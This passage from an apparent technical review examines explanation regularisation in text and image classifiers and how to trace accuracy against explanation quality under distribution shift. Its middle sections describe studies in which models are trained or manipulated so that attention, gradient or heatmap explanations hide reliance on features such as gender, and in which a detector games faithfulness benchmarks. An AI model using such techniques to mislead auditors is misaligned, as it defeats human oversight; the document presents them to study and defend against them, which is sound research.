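A more basic objection is that a review with its key words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that a fall in confidence might come from the lost information or from the unusual input. The test itself causes this shift, which is separate from any shift between datasets. One remedy is to include randomly masked texts in training so that the model is familiar with them. Another is to retrain the model on data without the highlighted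 words, but then the test measures a different model from the original.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this weakness can distort the scores. They added a detector that recognises whether a text is complete, has its highlighted words missing or consists only of highlighted words. Complete texts went to the original classifier. For the other two kinds, the system returned whatever confidence would give the best score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations on ordinary reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than that of any unmodified method.

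Ordinary training would not produce such a detector, but some auxiliary losses train the model on cut-down inputs. Resck and colleagues' loss trains it to classify the rationale without the rest of the text, and two of the losses in *VisFIS* do something similar with images. A good sufficiency score may then partly reflect this training on cut-down inputs.

### Low attention without low reliance

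Attention weights are a convenient training target because the model already computes them. In the last layer of a typical text classifier, each word has a vector (a list of numbers), and the model bases its decision on a weighted average of these vectors. The guided attribution is often just these weights, which sum to one. The model can shift weight off a word in at least two ways while still using the word.

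A model can put little weight on "Ms" and still use gender in two ways. First, earlier layers mix information between words, so by the last layer the vector for "practices" may also encode that the previous word was "Ms". The model can then put its weight on "practices" instead. Second, the model can change the size of the vectors. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1.

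In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to put little attention on words that were essential for high accuracy. They added a penalty of −λ log(1 − A), where A is the share of attention on those words. In one task, a model identified the gender of the subject of a short biography, and the labels came from the pronouns. A recurrent network, which reads words in sequence and passes information along, scored 100% with the pronouns and 63.3% without them. At λ = 0.1, attention on the pronouns fell from 96.8% to less than a millionth of one percent, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

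With the attention on the pronouns set to exactly zero after training, the recurrent network still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly, so other words' vectors must have carried the pronouns' information. A simpler network with no mixing between words dropped to about 50%. Its pronoun vectors had grown much longer during training, which compensated for their tiny attention weights.

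The trick did not always work. On film reviews with an irrelevant sentence added, the penalty at λ = 1 lowered the recurrent network's accuracy from 76.9% to 61.0%, while BERT stayed above 90%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lacked the capacity to minimise both losses.

These experiments were designed to produce deceptive explanations, but their loss only penalised attention to certain words, much as explanation regularisation penalises attention outside a rationale. However, Pruthi and colleagues did favour deceptive results by keeping only models whose accuracy stayed within 2% of the original. The common practice of choosing λ by task performance creates a similar bias. Ferreira and colleagues found that ordinary guidance of last-layer attention also left other attributions almost unchanged.

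One remedy is to apply the penalty to an attribution that covers the whole network, such as attention rollout. Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, so the penalty also affects the earlier layers, where information from different words mixes. The model then has fewer places to move the information, although rollout still ignores the length of the vectors that the weights multiply.

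Altered attention can mislead people too. Pruthi and colleagues asked three graduate students whether gender had influenced a model that classified people as physicians or surgeons. When shown the original attention, the students said yes for 66% of predictions. When shown the manipulated attention, they never said yes, although the model still relied on gender. Their average trust in the highlights fell only from 3.00 to 2.67 out of 4. The study is tiny, and it measures whether explanations persuade people. A test of usefulness would have to check whether explanations help people predict what the model will do.

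### Flat gradients and unused directions

Gradients measure only the effect of very small changes in the input, so they can miss a feature that the model depends on. Suppose a feature b is always +1 or −1 and the model's output is tanh(10b), which rises steeply at zero. The output is almost exactly +1 or −1, so b determines the decision completely. But the slope at both values is only about 0.0000001, so a penalty on the gradient would be close to zero.

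Integrated gradients, another attribution method, would detect the model's reliance on b. It adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. From b = 0 to b = 1, the path crosses half of the steep step, and the total is almost exactly 1. A deletion test that sets b to zero would also reveal this reliance.

Another weakness comes from combinations of inputs that never occur. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate it with a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. The bank then adds taxes paid, which always equal 0.4 × income, and changes the score to

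0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes).

The last term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradients are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender looks negligible.

Realistic images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so many directions in pixel space lead away from realistic images. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier with bounded gradients, another exists that agrees with it on all realistic data but has almost any chosen gradient map. After rescaling, the mean squared error between the actual and chosen maps is at most d/D, where d is the number of ways the data vary and D is the number of input features. With 100 kinds of variation and 10,000 pixels, the error is at most 0.01.

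The defence keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along realistic changes. In the bank example, a realistic change raises taxes by 0.4 for each unit of income. The gradient along that direction is 400.1 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 0.1, the original weight on income, so gender stands out again at 0.9. For images, the realistic directions are unknown, so the defence depends on estimating them well.

### Experiments with manipulated models

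In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned image classifiers with the same form of combined loss as explanation regularisation, but chose the penalty to make the explanations misleading. One version pushed the heatmap towards a fixed area, such as the border of the image. The same penalty would be ordinary explanation guidance if the fixed area were replaced with a box drawn by an annotator.

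The manipulation of ResNet50, a standard image network, targeted Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. It met the study's criterion for success on 97.3% of 10,000 test images, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%.

A second attribution method did not always expose the manipulation. Heo and colleagues targeted layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and fooled it on 83.2% of images. This also fooled a gradient method on 81.1% and Grad-CAM on 42.1%. Targeting Grad-CAM instead fooled the other two methods on less than 1% of images. An unguided attribution is therefore a weak check if it is vulnerable to the same changes as the guided one.

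A deletion test exposed the false heatmap of a model that Heo and colleagues had manipulated. When they removed parts of the image in the order given by the original model's heatmap, the manipulated model's confidence fell almost exactly as the original's had. Removing parts in the order given by the new heatmap reduced confidence less than removing them in a random order. The manipulated model was still using the parts of the image that the original heatmap had highlighted.

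*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) reports similar results with text. They merged a classifier with a small network that had large gradients on the first word but almost no effect on the output. The merged model gave the same answer as the original on 99% of sentences in a sentiment task. Plain gradients ranked the first word highest in 99.5% of sentences, up from 8.3% for the original. With integrated gradients, the share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, but it reached 47.8% when they also trained the original classifier to have small gradients. Gradient penalties also shrink a classifier's gradients, so integrated gradients can still fail as a check on models trained with them, though they are a better check than plain gradients.

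In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) kept the model fixed and showed that barely visible changes to an image could turn its heatmap into almost any chosen picture while the output stayed nearly constant. They trace this to sharp bends in the network's output, where the gradient changes direction over a short distance. Their defence computes the heatmap from a smoothed copy of the network, which largely restores the original heatmap. These results show that a gradient at a single point is fragile, but not that a training penalty would have the same effect as smoothing.

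Averaging over many points helps for the same reason. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an input, and to fool it convincingly, Heo and colleagues had to accept a drop of about ten points in the model's top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses). Resck and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving attributions out of the loss, because they do not want to train the model to adjust its explainer.

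### A protocol for a sweep

These results suggest scoring the model at every λ, including λ = 0, in at least three ways besides accuracy:

- plausibility or localisation with the guided attribution;
- the same measure with an unguided attribution that works differently, such as integrated gradients when the loss uses last-layer attention;
- a deletion test of the guided attribution, with a random deletion of the same size for comparison.

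The random deletion gives a rough idea of how much confidence the model loses merely because the input looks strange. It also helps to repeat Heo and colleagues' test by deleting the parts that the λ = 0 model highlighted. If the penalised model's confidence falls as much as the λ = 0 model's, the penalty probably changed little about the decision.

The table gives the likely meaning of each pattern, compared with λ = 0.

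| Guided score | Unguided score | Deletion test | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Holds or improves | The model relies more on the marked parts. |
| Rises | Flat | Worsens | The penalty changed the heatmap but not the decision. |
| Rises | Flat | Holds or improves | Unclear. The unguided method may have missed a real change, so a third method is needed. |
| Rises | Rises | Worsens | Both attributions may share a weakness, or the deletion test may be unreliable on these inputs. |
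| Flat | Flat | Holds | The penalty is too weak to affect the explanations, and any change in accuracy has another cause. |

All of these tests need to cover both ID and OOD inputs. If the first pattern appears on ID data and the second on OOD data, the model learned to use the marked parts only in familiar cases, and its ID explanations don't reliably show how it behaves elsewhere. If both scores rise on OOD data and the deletion test holds but accuracy falls, the model probably uses the marked parts, but they are not enough for accurate predictions on the new data.

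Measuring plausibility on OOD data requires rationales for that data, which few datasets include. Ferreira and colleagues had a language model draft rationales for 50 Yelp reviews, then corrected the drafts. Deletion tests don't need rationales, so they can be run on any OOD dataset. For images, researchers can also replace the background with another realistic one instead of blanking it out. This tests the model's reliance on the background directly, without an attribution method, and the input is less unnatural than an image with a blank background.

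## How is the joint curve traced, and what can distort it?

One axis of the joint curve is accuracy on shifted data, which depends heavily on the choice of shift and the models used for comparison. A sweep can distort the curve further, for instance if a researcher keeps only the best of many noisy runs.

### Which shift, and how new is it?

A test is no longer zero-shot if a researcher uses accuracy on the target data to choose λ, the stopping point or the random seed.

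Pre-training is harder to control. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examined standard benchmarks that show the same classes in several visual styles, and found that the styles are not well separated. CLIP scores highly on these benchmarks, possibly because its pre-training data included similar images. Every model in the sweep had the same pre-training, so comparisons between values of λ are still fair. But the accuracies may be higher than they would be on unfamiliar images.

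Researchers use several kinds of shifted test:

- Unseen datasets come from another source but have the same task, such as reviews from a different website.
- Contrast sets are test examples that people have edited slightly to change their meaning, for instance from "big dog" to "small dog". Joshi and colleagues score them by contrast consistency, the share of examples for which the model gets the original and every edited version right. This is strict. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 66% of examples that have three edited versions.
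- Functional tests use sentences built from templates to check one ability at a time, such as handling negation or typos. They can test almost anything, but the sentences are less realistic.
- Worst-group accuracy, such as accuracy on waterbirds on land, is noisy when the group is small. With 100 images and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about five points.
- Natural image shifts use unmodified photographs. They include new test sets collected separately, neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, and images selected because an existing model got them wrong.

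Natural shifts differ from synthetic ones, which alter existing images, for example by adding noise or blur. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. Waterbirds is also synthetic, because its birds are pasted onto backgrounds, so a good joint curve on it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

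### What an average can hide

Suppose 80% of the OOD images are of one kind and 20% are of another. A penalty raises accuracy on the first kind from 80% to 82% and lowers it on the second from 60% to 52%. Average accuracy stays at 76%, so the curve looks flat even though accuracy on the second kind fell considerably.

Such reversals occur in real benchmarks. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied benchmarks on which models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of the OOD data, where the relationship was reversed. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the models with the best ID accuracy got wrong.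 Some chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

Because the method searches for reversals, the subsets it finds are not typical. The study also compares many different models rather than one model at several values of λ. But reversals could also occur in a sweep over λ, so it makes sense to plot a curve for each dataset or known group alongside the average.

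### Comparing OOD gains with ID accuracy

A rise in OOD accuracy may simply reflect a better classifier. For ImageNet models trained without special robustness methods, Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new reproduction of that test set. They therefore use two measures:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from ID accuracy

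relative robustness = OOD accuracy with the intervention − OOD accuracy without it

The prediction comes from a straight line fitted to the accuracies of ordinary models, with each accuracy p converted to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)). In the invented example below, the line is logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.8.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
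|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 90% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty A | 92% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0 | +3.6 |
| Penalty B | 88% | 79.0% | 76.7% | +2.3 | −1.2 |

Penalty A helps, but no more than would be expected of any change that raised ID accuracy by two points. Penalty B makes the model unusually robust for its ID accuracy, but the ordinary model is still more accurate on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues found the same pattern as penalty B's in models trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. On one set of video frames, these models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the relative robustness of those based on ResNet50 averaged −8.5 points.

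If ID accuracy falls while OOD accuracy rises, both measures are positive for any upward-sloping line. This is the clearest result a sweep can give, and it happened at first in the three-feature model.

The straight-line relationship between ID and OOD accuracy is less reliable when the training data contain shortcuts. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped relationship instead. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the relationship turned negative on a version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST with misleading colours and many wrong labels. Researchers often test explanation penalties on data with shortcuts, so they need to fit the baseline to ordinary models on the same dataset.

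*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the standard measure of effective robustness uses a single in-distribution (ID) test set. This measure suits a sweep, where all models have the same training data, but not a comparison between fine-tuned models and the original CLIP.

### Running the sweep

1. Train a baseline at λ = 0 with the same code, data and settings as the other models.
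2. Increase λ by a constant factor, for example 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Resck and colleagues covered this range on a logarithmic scale when they tested an earlier method that trains attention. What matters is the ratio between the two losses, so the step from 0.01 to 0.1 may change as much as the step from 10 to 100. A grid in steps of ten would miss everything between 0 and 10.
3. Add one very large value, such as 10,000, at which the model should largely ignore the task. If accuracy hasn't collapsed there, the grid probably doesn't cover the whole range.
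4. Repeat every setting with several random seeds, and use the same seeds at each λ. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of 0.63 points. A gap of less than about 1.3 points could then easily be noise.
5. Give every λ the same number of training steps and the same number of attempts at tuning other settings. With plain gradient descent, a large λ also makes each update larger, much as a higher learning rate would, so a learning rate tuned only at λ = 0 puts strong penalties at a disadvantage.
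6. Record the unweighted explanation loss that each model reached, on both training and held-out data.

With five seeds, these eight settings require 40 training runs. If accuracy or explanation quality jumps between two neighbouring values, adding more values in between is worthwhile.

The last step matters because λ has no absolute scale. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that the effect of a penalty weight is hard to predict even within one task. In one of their experiments, it took seven complete training runs to find a penalty weight that set half the network's parameters to zero.

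Two methods that use the same explanation loss can be compared by plotting accuracy against the loss each one reaches, instead of against λ. If they use different losses, the comparison needs a common measure, such as plausibility under an unguided attribution.

### A compromise that no weight selects

The Pareto front excludes any model that another dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose three models have these scores:

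| Model | Accuracy | Explanation quality |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.90 |

None of the three models dominates another, so all are on the front. If we choose the model with the highest value of accuracy + λ × quality, Q beats P only if 0.84 + 0.50λ > 0.90 + 0.20λ, which requires λ > 0.2. Q beats R only if 0.84 + 0.50λ > 0.80 + 0.90λ, which requires λ < 0.1. No λ satisfies both, so Q is never chosen. As λ rises, the choice switches from P to R at λ = 1/7.

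Q lies below the straight line from P to R. At an accuracy of 0.84, the line is at a quality of 0.62 and Q is only at 0.50. But nobody can deploy a point on the line between P and R, and Q is the best choice for someone who needs an accuracy of at least 0.82. A finer grid of weights would not help find Q.

The same failure can occur with a continuous range of models. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a task loss cos x and a penalty loss sin x, with x from 0 to π/2. Every x in that range is on the front, but minimising cos x + λ sin x gives x = π/2 for any λ below 1 and x = 0 for any λ above 1, never a value in between.

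A weighted sum can find the whole front if both losses are convex (bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between two points on the surface never passes below it). Resck and colleagues made their losses convex by keeping the language model fixed and training only the final classification layer. This also removed the randomness from training. However, the penalty then cannot change the features that earlier layers compute, including any shortcuts.

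This guarantee does not extend to full neural networks. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes that changing the weights yields only solutions on the convex part of the front. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) derives the exact conditions under which weighted sums can reach the whole front with linear models, and concludes that in general they cannot.

### Setting a cap

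An alternative is to minimise the task loss subject to a cap on the explanation loss:

minimise task loss, subject to auxiliary loss ≤ ε

In the three-model example, if explanation loss is defined as one minus quality, P has a loss of 0.8, Q 0.5 and R 0.1. A cap of ε = 0.6 rules out P, and Q is the more accurate of the other two, so a sweep over ε can find Q. In principle, such a sweep can find every model on the front.

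One way to train with a cap is to let λ change during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (auxiliary loss − ε))

Here η is a small step size. The researcher chooses the cap on the explanation loss, and training finds the weight λ, which rises while the loss is above the cap and falls while it is below. For example, if the cap is 0.5, the current loss is 0.7 and η is 0.1, then λ rises by 0.02.

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with an adaptive method on a task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried hit the target, but the adaptive method did for a wide range of step sizes.

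Caps have problems too, since a cap may be too tight for any model to meet, and λ can oscillate instead of settling. On the cosine example, the adaptive method needed a damped update rule to find the right answer. A model can also meet the cap on training data but exceed it on new data, which is a particular concern under distribution shift. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, but accept that a penalty may suit a softer preference better.

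### Choosing weights adaptively and combining gradients

Resck and colleagues used an algorithm called NISE to choose weights for 30 models. It starts with two solutions far apart on the front, computes the weight at which they score equally well, and trains a model at that weight. If the new model beats both, the algorithm repeats the process on either side of it. Unlike a fixed grid, this places training runs where the front still has gaps. But NISE uses weighted sums, so it still needs convex losses to find the whole front. For the three models above, it would start with P and R, try λ = 1/7, find nothing better and stop without finding Q.

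Other methods combine the gradients of the two losses at each training step. The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) looks for the shortest vector of the form αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the task loss and the auxiliary loss. For two losses the answer is

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², limited to values between 0 and 1.

Suppose the task loss has gradient g₁ = (2, 0) and the auxiliary loss has gradient g₂ = (−1, 1). With λ = 1, ordinary training steps against their sum, (1, 1). The sum is at right angles to g₂, so a small step reduces the task loss and leaves the auxiliary loss almost unchanged. MGDA gives α = 0.4 and the direction (0.2, 0.6), and a small step against it reduces both losses. MGDA stops when no direction reduces both.

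Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025), in *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, applied MGDA to a neural network and a simple model trained to imitate it. They report that the simple model's fidelity to the network improved by more than 99%, while the network's accuracy fell by less than three points. Fouladi and Rahmani (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*, use a related rule for time-series models, where an expert specifies which features should matter more. The rule averages the two gradients when they point in similar directions. When they conflict, it combines only the parts at right angles to each other.

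These methods are a poor substitute for a sweep, because a run of MGDA produces one model and has no setting for moving along the curve. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) also covers methods that produce a finite set of models or a continuous range of them, and these are better suited to tracing a joint curve. All of them work on training losses, so none guarantees a compromise on OOD data.

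### Training losses and test scores

The joint curve plots test scores instead of the two training losses, so it can bend back as λ rises, or both scores can improve together. Resck and colleagues, for example, use an auxiliary loss that trains the model to classify from the rationale alone, but they measure plausibility by comparing LIME's explanations with the rationale. Their two losses conflict on the training data, as expected, but the test curves vary in shape.

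A model on the front in training can therefore be off it in testing. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that, with enough data, the front found on a sample approximately includes all the truly optimal compromises, but it may also include models that are close to optimal on only some of the measures. Plotting the two training losses next to the test scores helps locate the problem. If the training curve is smooth and the test curve is not, the likely causes are noise, a mismatch between the loss and the measure, or the distribution shift. If the training curve is also ragged, the optimisation probably failed at some values of λ.

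### Picking the best of many runs

Suppose 30 runs produce equally good models with a true accuracy of 80%, and random variation has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best run will score about 82% on average. If explanation quality varies independently of accuracy, about four of the 30 models will be on the front, although there is no real difference between them. Those four will also appear to show a trade-off, because the front excludes any model that another beats on both measures, so accuracy always falls along it as explanation quality rises.

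Resck and colleagues note that no single model is best on both measures, and they take this as a further sign of a trade-off. In the example above, noise alone would produce that result 29 times out of 30. Their runs are deterministic and share a test set, so the calculation does not apply exactly, but the argument is weak without an estimate of the noise. They also picked their preferred models by hand from plots of test results, so the reported gains for those models are probably slightly too large.

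Researchers often summarise a front by its hypervolume. With two measures, this is the area between the front and a reference point that represents poor performance. For P, Q and R, with a reference point of 0.5 for accuracy and 0 for quality, it is

0.2 × (0.90 − 0.5) + 0.3 × (0.84 − 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.5) = 0.302.

A rival method that produced a single model with an accuracy of 0.89 and a quality of 0.60 would score 0.60 × 0.39 = 0.234, which is lower than the three-model front's score. If the reference accuracy is 0.78 instead, the front scores 0.050 and the rival scores higher, at 0.066. Researchers should fix the reference point before seeing the results and report it. Chance accuracy and the quality score of random attributions are natural choices.

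Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, show how searching harder can make a front look better while it gets worse. They tuned a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on credit data for precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that are flagged). They selected the front on validation data, which is held out for making choices, and evaluated the selected models on separate test data. On the test data, some of these models dominated others, so they computed two hypervolumes. The optimistic one leaves out the dominated models, and the pessimistic one leaves out the models that dominate another.

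| Settings tried | Validation hypervolume | Optimistic test hypervolume | Pessimistic test hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

As the number of settings increased from 200 to 500, the validation score rose and the pessimistic score fell. A user who picked a model from the validation front could have ended up with a poor one.

Selecting the front on validation data is sounder than evaluating every run on test data and drawing the front there. Feurer and colleagues object that the latter uses test data to select models and rewards methods simply for producing more of them. Instead, one can average each λ over its seeds, select the front on validation data, and then plot all the selected models on test data, including any that turn out to be dominated. Rao and colleagues also select their fronts on validation data and evaluate every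 selected model on the test set.

For a zero-shot test, the validation data must be ID, so models selected on it may do badly under shift. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows this risk on the Follicles image dataset. The validation score was the average accuracy over groups defined by whether the shortcut was present. Models with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test data, and some did worse than the uncorrected model. The model with the best validation score was still the best in testing, but when an automatic method supplied the shortcut labels, selection was little better than picking a model at random.

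### Stopping time as a second dial

Training time also affects OOD accuracy. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021), the effective robustness of pre-trained models rose during fine-tuning, peaked and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on two other shifted test sets. Effective robustness fell even while ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising, because OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline predicted. Models trained from scratch showed no significant effective robustness at any stage.

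Later results suggest that the effect depends on the setting. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that ID and OOD performance both declined slightly after training converged, probably because of ordinary overfitting. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, stopping training before the model had fitted all the wrong labels restored the positive relationship between ID and OOD accuracy.

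This matters for a sweep because a penalty can slow learning of the task. After the same number of steps, a model with a large λ may resemble an ordinary model from earlier in training. Its effective robustness would then be higher, and the researcher might credit the explanations for an effect of stopping early. Training each model to convergence doesn't solve the problem, since the models would then differ in training time.

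Rao and colleagues trained each configuration at three values of λ and selected the front from the models saved after every epoch (a full pass through the training data). The front shows the available compromises, but neighbouring models on it may differ in training time as well as in λ.

To separate the effect of the penalty from that of shorter training, a researcher can apply the same stopping rule at every λ, based on ID validation data, and save the λ = 0 model at regular intervals. Plotting ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and explanation quality for these saved models shows what shorter training achieves without a penalty. If the penalised models lie on the same path, stopping early would have worked as well and needed no rationales. If they have better explanations or higher OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy, the penalty contributed something beyond the effect of shorter training.

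## What happens to text classifiers as the weight rises?

The four studies of text classifiers most relevant to the joint curve disagree. One reports large OOD gains, another finds that such gains are largely unrelated to explanations, and the other two find small or inconsistent improvements. Only one of the four tested OOD accuracy over a wide range of λ. The others compare λ = 0 with one or two stronger settings, which is too few to show the curve's full shape.

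### Large gains at a single weight

The most optimistic results come from ER-Test, by Joshi and colleagues. They fine-tuned BigBird, a language model that accepts long texts, with three random seeds per setting. For sentiment, they trained on SST, a set of short extracts from film reviews, and tested on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and Movies, a set of full-length film reviews. For inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI.

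They combined three sources of attributions with six ways of measuring disagreement with the rationale. The sources were input-times-gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient; last-layer attention; and UNIREX, which trains a model to produce the scores. One measure, absolute error, is the average gap between a word's score and its rationale value (1 if marked, 0 if not). Another, the order loss, is more lenient and requires only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one.

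The table gives accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for inference. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the classes.

| Penalty | SST (ID) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (ID) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input-times-gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input-times-gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
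| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

Of the 18 combinations, 14 beat ordinary training on Movies and 15 did so on MNLI. But the choice of combination mattered as much as the presence of a penalty. Input-times-gradient with the order loss scored best on MNLI but was 5.3 points below ordinary training on Movies, where UNIREX with cross-entropy was 15.2 points below.

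On SST, all 18 combinations scored between 93.8% and 94.9%, but on e-SNLI macro F1 ranged from 69.1 to 79.1. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the penalties have little effect on in-distribution performance. The best combination on MNLI also gained 2.9 points on e-SNLI, so part of its 9.1-point gain under shift may reflect a classifier that is better overall.

A researcher could have found good combinations without looking at the OOD data. Input-times-gradient with the order loss scored highest on the e-SNLI development split and was also the best on MNLI. Attention with the order loss scored highest on the SST development split and reached 95.5% on Movies.

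The sentiment gains are uncertain because the ordinary model's accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across seeds. With three seeds per model, the 5.7-point gain for input-times-gradient with absolute error has a standard error of about four points. The best MNLI gain is more certain, at 9.1 points with a standard error of about 3.3.

Joshi and colleagues set λ to 1 whenever they used regularisation, so ER-Test gives OOD accuracy at only two values of λ, 0 and 1. A gain between them could mean that accuracy rises steadily, rises and then falls, or levels off before λ reaches 1. They measured neither plausibility nor faithfulness, so the paper doesn't show how interpretability changes with λ.

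### Clues to the source of the gains

ER-Test also uses contrast sets and functional tests to check more closely what the classifiers learned. Contrast consistency measures how often a model is right about an original example and all its edited versions. On IMDb film reviews, input-times-gradient with absolute error raised it from 73.9% to 81.5%. On the inference task, the order loss raised accuracy on edited examples from 43.7% to 52.8%, but consistency fell slightly, from 16.8% to 16.2%.

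Results on the functional tests were also mixed. On templates that turn a negative statement into a positive one, input-times-gradient with absolute error cut the failure rate from 59.7% to 37.5%. On templates that turn a positive statement into a negative one and add distracting text, the failure rate rose from 32.2% to 35.0%. When the test negated the first sentence of an inference example, the ordinary model and all five penalised models in the comparison failed on 92% to 100% of cases.

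Joshi and colleagues also replaced the rationales for individual texts with a general list of about 170,000 sentiment words and phrases, marking any that appeared in each text. With input-times-gradient and absolute error, accuracy on Movies was 95.8% with the list and 95.5% with the individual rationales. On Yelp, it was 94.1% with the list and 94.6% with the individual rationales. If the gains are real, a crude list of sentiment words seems to be enough to produce most of them.

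Accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of rationales. Joshi and colleagues gave rationales to a random 5%, 15% or 50% of the training texts and made sure that at least a third of each training batch had them. Accuracy on Movies was 89.8% with no rationales, 92.4% at 5%, 86.2% at 15%, 89.8% at 50% and 95.5% when all the texts had them. If the information in the rationales drove the improvement, accuracy should rise more smoothly. Noise between seeds is the most likely reason it did not.

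In another experiment, which started from 1,000 labelled texts, Joshi and colleagues report that 30 minutes of adding rationales improved accuracy about as much as 24 hours of labelling new texts. By their timings, half an hour yields 16 rationales and a day yields 615 labels. Sixteen rationales can hardly teach a model much about which words matter, which suggests that the result is noise or that the penalty helps as general regularisation whatever the rationales contain. Testing random rationales, as Shrestha and colleagues did in visual question answering, would help separate these explanations, but ER-Test has no such control.

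### The same experiment with fifteen seeds

Ferreira and colleagues repeated much of the sentiment experiment with 15 seeds per setting. They used BigBird, SST and absolute error again, and tried three values of λ (0.6, 1.0 and 1.4). They kept the value with the lowest cross-entropy, which was 1.0 for every attribution method, so their setting also matches ER-Test's.

The large gain for input-times-gradient did not recur. On Movies, the penalty raised macro F1 from 91.0 to 91.1, with a standard error of about 1.4 on the difference. Attention guidance still raised it from 91.0 to 93.1, though ER-Test had found a gain of 6.3 points in accuracy for the same penalty. The two studies are statistically compatible, because three seeds are too few to reliably distinguish a gain of zero from one of six points, but the estimate from 15 seeds should count for much more.

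Even the gain from attention guidance may not mean that a typical model improved. The standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4 on Movies, and Ferreira and colleagues found that badly performing runs accounted for much of the difference in averages. Suppose 12 of 15 runs score 93 and the other three score 83, for an average of 91.0. If a penalty raises two of the three bad runs to 93 and doesn't change the rest, the average rises to 92.3, although 13 of the 15 runs are no better. Having fewer bad runs helps anyone who trains a single model, but it is a different benefit from better generalisation across all runs.

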